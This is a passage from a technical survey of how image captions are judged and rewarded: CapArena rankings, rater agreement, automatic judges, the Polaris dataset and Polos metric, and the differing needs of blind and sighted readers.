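| Source of captions | Rating | Comparisons with human captions | Human captions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1171 | 83 | 51% |
| People | 1142 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1141 | 61 | 55% |
| InternVL2-26B | 1139 | 76 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1130 | 82 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1105 | 60 | 47% |
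| GPT-4o mini | 1037 | 60 | 64% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1015 | 61 | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 638 | 68 | 99% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that leading models have reached or even surpassed human performance. The votes support the claim that models have reached human performance, but not that they have surpassed it. GPT-4o won 49% of its direct comparisons with people, with a standard error of about five percentage points. It is rated higher than people because of its results against other models.

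Human captions were rated clearly above model captions in THumB, but about level with those of the best models in CapArena. Better models probably explain much of this change, but CapArena also uses longer descriptions, which give a human writer more chances to overlook something. In one example, GPT-4o mentioned a poster in a window that the human description left out. CapArena's models date from 2024, so its ranking does not cover current captioners.

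The votes also reflect the annotators' instructions. Cheng and colleagues told them to penalise hallucinations heavily, penalise needless length, and imagine describing the image to someone with a visual impairment. Annotators who enjoyed long, atmospheric captions were supposed to set that preference aside.

### How far raters agree

When different annotators judged 400 of CapArena's pairs, they agreed in 78.2% of cases. Cheng and colleagues also report 68.3% agreement when a tie counts as a third possible answer. The higher figure probably excludes ties, though they do not explain the difference. With ties included, agreement was 81% for models far apart in the ranking and 62% for those closest together.

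Suppose each rater independently chooses the more popular caption with the same probability $p$ for every pair. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so agreement of 78.2% gives $p=0.88$, and about one vote in eight would go against the more popular caption. In the Bradley-Terry model, this value of $p$ corresponds to a reward difference of about 2. DPO with one vote per pair can push the difference far above 2. This overshoot is worse if both captions come from the same captioner, because such pairs probably resemble CapArena's hardest comparisons.

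Cheng and colleagues attribute most disagreement to different views of what matters in an image. More careful annotation would not remove such disagreement. Collecting several votes per pair would at least show how divided people are, and a reward model could learn from that.

Kasai and colleagues report much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. But their second annotator checked and revised the first one's scores instead of scoring the captions independently. It is easier to agree with a score after seeing it, so these figures are not comparable with CapArena's.

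### Length and automatic judges

Cheng and colleagues tested how well automatic scores reproduce CapArena's results. The first column below gives the percentage of votes each score matched, counting a tie as a third possible answer. The second gives the rank correlation between the score's ordering of the models and the human ordering.

| Judge | Votes matched (%) | Correlation with human ranking |
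|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 68.3 | – |
| GPT-4o, with a human caption | 62.7 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 0.93 |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5 | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6 | 0.79 |
| CIDEr | 38.4 | −0.28 |
| CLIP-Score | 32.5 | −0.57 |

In CapArena, always choosing the longer caption matched annotators' votes more often than METEOR did, even though annotators were told not to favour length. This does not prove bias, because longer captions usually contain more information and the stronger models may write more. For the models closest in rank, the length rule matched only 52% of votes. A direct test of length bias would compare a caption with a padded version containing the same facts, but CapArena does not include one.

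CLIP-Score agrees fairly well with people about short captions, but here it matched their votes no more often than random guessing, and it tended to rank the better models lower. A variant adapted for longer text also had a negative correlation (−0.23). These results are a strong reason not to use CLIP-Score as the reward for a captioner that writes paragraphs.

GPT-4o ranked the models almost as people did, although it matched fewer individual votes than another annotator would. Across models, its estimated win rates differed from the human ones by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for METEOR. Random errors on individual votes largely cancel over hundreds of comparisons, but a consistent preference for one model's captions does not. GPT-4o was also one of the models being ranked, so it could have overestimated its own win rate by more than the average error.

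The first column matters more for training because the reward is used to compare individual captions. For the models closest in rank, GPT-4o matched 56% of votes, while two annotators agreed with each other 62% of the time.

CapArena-Auto, the automated version of the test, uses GPT-4o to compare a model's captions with those of three other models on 600 images, for about $4. Its prompt includes seven of the eight guidelines given to human annotators and omits the one about length. Longer captions don't always score higher. GPT-4o averages 116 words and scores 44.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash averages 417 words and scores 30.8, and a Hunyuan model averages 354 words and scores −26.0. The judge could still have a length bias that a captioner trained on its choices could exploit.

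### Ratings for training a reward model

A few thousand votes are enough to rank 15 sources of captions, but training a reward model takes many more judgments. *Polos* (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) presents the Polaris dataset, for which 550 crowdworkers rated captions from ten models on a five-point scale, considering fluency, relevance and descriptiveness together. Wada and colleagues dropped raters who answered suspiciously fast or always gave the same score.

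The paper that introduced Polaris describes the dataset as containing 131,020 human judgments. That is the number of captions, each rated by about eight people, so the dataset represents roughly a million individual ratings. The paper also describes Polaris as about ten times larger than standard datasets, but this comparison leaves out Google's ratings of a similar number of captions.

| Dataset | Items judged | Judgments per item | Type of judgment | Reported consistency |
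|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ratings | About 130,000 short captions | About 10 | Yes or no | 85% of repeated averages within 0.25 |
| Polaris | 131,020 short captions | About 8 | 1 to 5 | None |
| THumB | 2,500 short captions | 2, the second a revision | 1 to 5 for precision and recall | Kappa of 0.86 and 0.82 |
| CapArena | 6,522 votes on pairs of long captions | Mostly 1 | Better, worse or tie | 78% agreement |

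Polos is a learned score trained on Polaris. It uses CLIP and a language network to turn the caption, the image and each reference caption into vectors. For reference $i$, it combines these vectors with their differences and products into a list of features $h_i$, and a small network predicts the rating:

$$\hat y=\max_i\,\sigma\big(\text{MLP}(h_i)\big)$$

MLP is the small network. Because of the maximum, a caption needs to match only one reference well. Training uses the same squared-error loss as Sharma and colleagues' reward model.

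On held-out Polaris captions, Polos had a rank correlation of 57.8 with the ratings, compared with 52.3 for CLIP-Score and 52.1 for CIDEr. In other data, which Polos was not trained on, people had chosen between two machine-written captions. Polos picked the more popular caption 79.0% of the time, compared with 70.4% for CLIP-Score.

Polos would still be a risky reward. Removing the image lowered its correlation on Polaris by only 0.7 points, so it gets most of its information from the reference captions and may not recognise a correct detail that those captions omit. Wada and colleagues examined 100 of its large errors. In 29 cases, it overrated a caption that lacked important details, so a captioner trained on this score could learn to leave things out. It overrated a caption with incorrect details in 22 cases. In another 15, it underrated a correct caption that focused on a different part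 of the image from the references.

Polaris captions average nine words, and Polos does not transfer well to long ones. It matched 47.9% of CapArena's votes, fewer than the length rule did. Like Google's ratings, Polaris is also limited to ordinary output from existing captioners.

### What blind and low-vision readers want

Blind people have contributed little to the largest datasets. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* notes that crowdsourcing platforms are inaccessible to blind workers. None of CapArena's annotators had a visual impairment, so they had to imagine what a reader with one would need.

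That need depends on where the image appears. Stangl and colleagues interviewed 28 blind and low-vision screen reader users about image descriptions on news sites, shops, blogs and other pages. According to *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), the kind of detail they wanted, and how specific it should be, varied with the setting. A description of a coat in a photograph may need to include its fabric and cut on a shop's website, but the name of the event in a news report. CLIP-Score and most of the rewards in earlier sections receive only an image and a caption, so they would give a description the same score on both pages.

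Preferences can conflict, for example over how to describe people. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) summarises research in which blind and low-vision users of social networks wanted to know a person's gender, race and appearance. In other research, blind and low-vision users considered concrete visual details more appropriate than identity categories, except in some contexts, such as when identity was central to the photograph's meaning. A reward based only on accuracy cannot determine when a caption should include such information.

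The clearest evidence that blind and sighted readers want different descriptions comes from charts. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021), 19 blind readers (63%) insisted that a description should not contain the author's interpretation or commentary. One asked for "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates". Among sighted readers, 37 (41%) found descriptions most useful when they told a story or drew a conclusion, and only four explicitly wanted such content left out. These figures count only views expressed in comments. The gap may be different for photographs, where interpretation can help convey a mood.

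A similar disagreement could affect caption votes. For a photograph of a mural, CapArena's annotators preferred a caption that described "possibly a deity or spiritual figure" to one that described a woman with long dark hair in a blue robe. They considered the first more informative. A blind reader who wants to interpret the mural might prefer the second caption.

Some studies collect judgments from blind and low-vision readers. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), 16 participants read Wikipedia articles before rating descriptions of the images in them. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), 12 participants compared descriptions that took account of the web page with ones that did not. They rated the descriptions on quality, relevance, plausibility and how well they could imagine the image, then chose between them. They could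 also expand a short description into a longer one, so no single length had to suit everyone.

These designs measure what readers need more directly than a vote by a sighted student does, but they produce little training data. The Wikipedia study collected four sets of ratings for each of 68 descriptions, or 272 in total. Fu and colleagues' alt-text dataset is larger, but it does not make up for this shortage because its preferred texts come from the people who posted the images.

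### Averaging readers with different needs

Let $k$ stand for a reader and the setting in which they meet an image, and let $P(k)$ be how often that combination occurs in the ratings. If the captioner receives only the image, its average reward is

$$\sum_k P(k)\sum_c p_\theta(c\mid I)\,r(c,I,k)=\sum_c p_\theta(c\mid I)\,\bar r(c,I),\qquad \bar r(c,I)=\sum_k P(k)\,r(c,I,k)$$

Training uses only the average rating $\bar r$, so it favours the caption with the highest average, even if each reader has some other caption that would suit them better.

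Suppose raters judge a plain caption and one that adds interpretation:

| | Plain caption | Interpretive caption |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by each sighted person | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Rating by each blind person | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average if 5% of raters are blind | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Average if 40% of raters are blind | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The plain caption has the higher average rating only if more than 20% of raters are blind, so the result depends on who rated the captions. Those raters may not resemble the people who will use the captions.

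Preference pairs and ratings can favor different captions. When 40% of raters are blind, the plain caption has the higher average rating, but the interpretive caption wins 60% of the votes because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss would therefore give the interpretive caption the higher reward.

A developer can give more weight to the intended readers' ratings, but with only a few hundred such ratings, the weighted average would be noisy. The developer could also give the captioner and the reward model the surrounding text and the reader's preferences, so that the best caption can depend on both. The captioner needs this information as well as the reward model, because otherwise it can't adapt its captions to the text or the reader.

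Separate scores are a simpler option. A developer can weight THumB's precision and recall differently for a shop and a social network without collecting the ratings again. *LOTUS* (Hirota, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to evaluation, with a leaderboard for detailed captions that covers quality, risks and social bias and also considers user preferences. But separate scores help only if they measure what the reader cares about. Neither precision nor recall would penalize an accurate but unwanted interpretation.

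### Evidence from captioners in use

CapArena tested publicly available commercial models, so it provides human evidence about captioners in real use. It does not show how much preference training contributed to their results, because the models differ in size, architecture and training data, and each went through several stages of training. A fair test would compare the same model before and after preference training.

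Google's side-by-side study of stored ratings made that comparison only for a research captioner, and the DiCO user study did not make it at all. Both studies showed people the captions outside the web pages where readers would encounter them. A stronger test of a deployed captioner would show its users descriptions from before and after preference training, on the pages they were already reading, and record which descriptions they found useful and which errors misled them.
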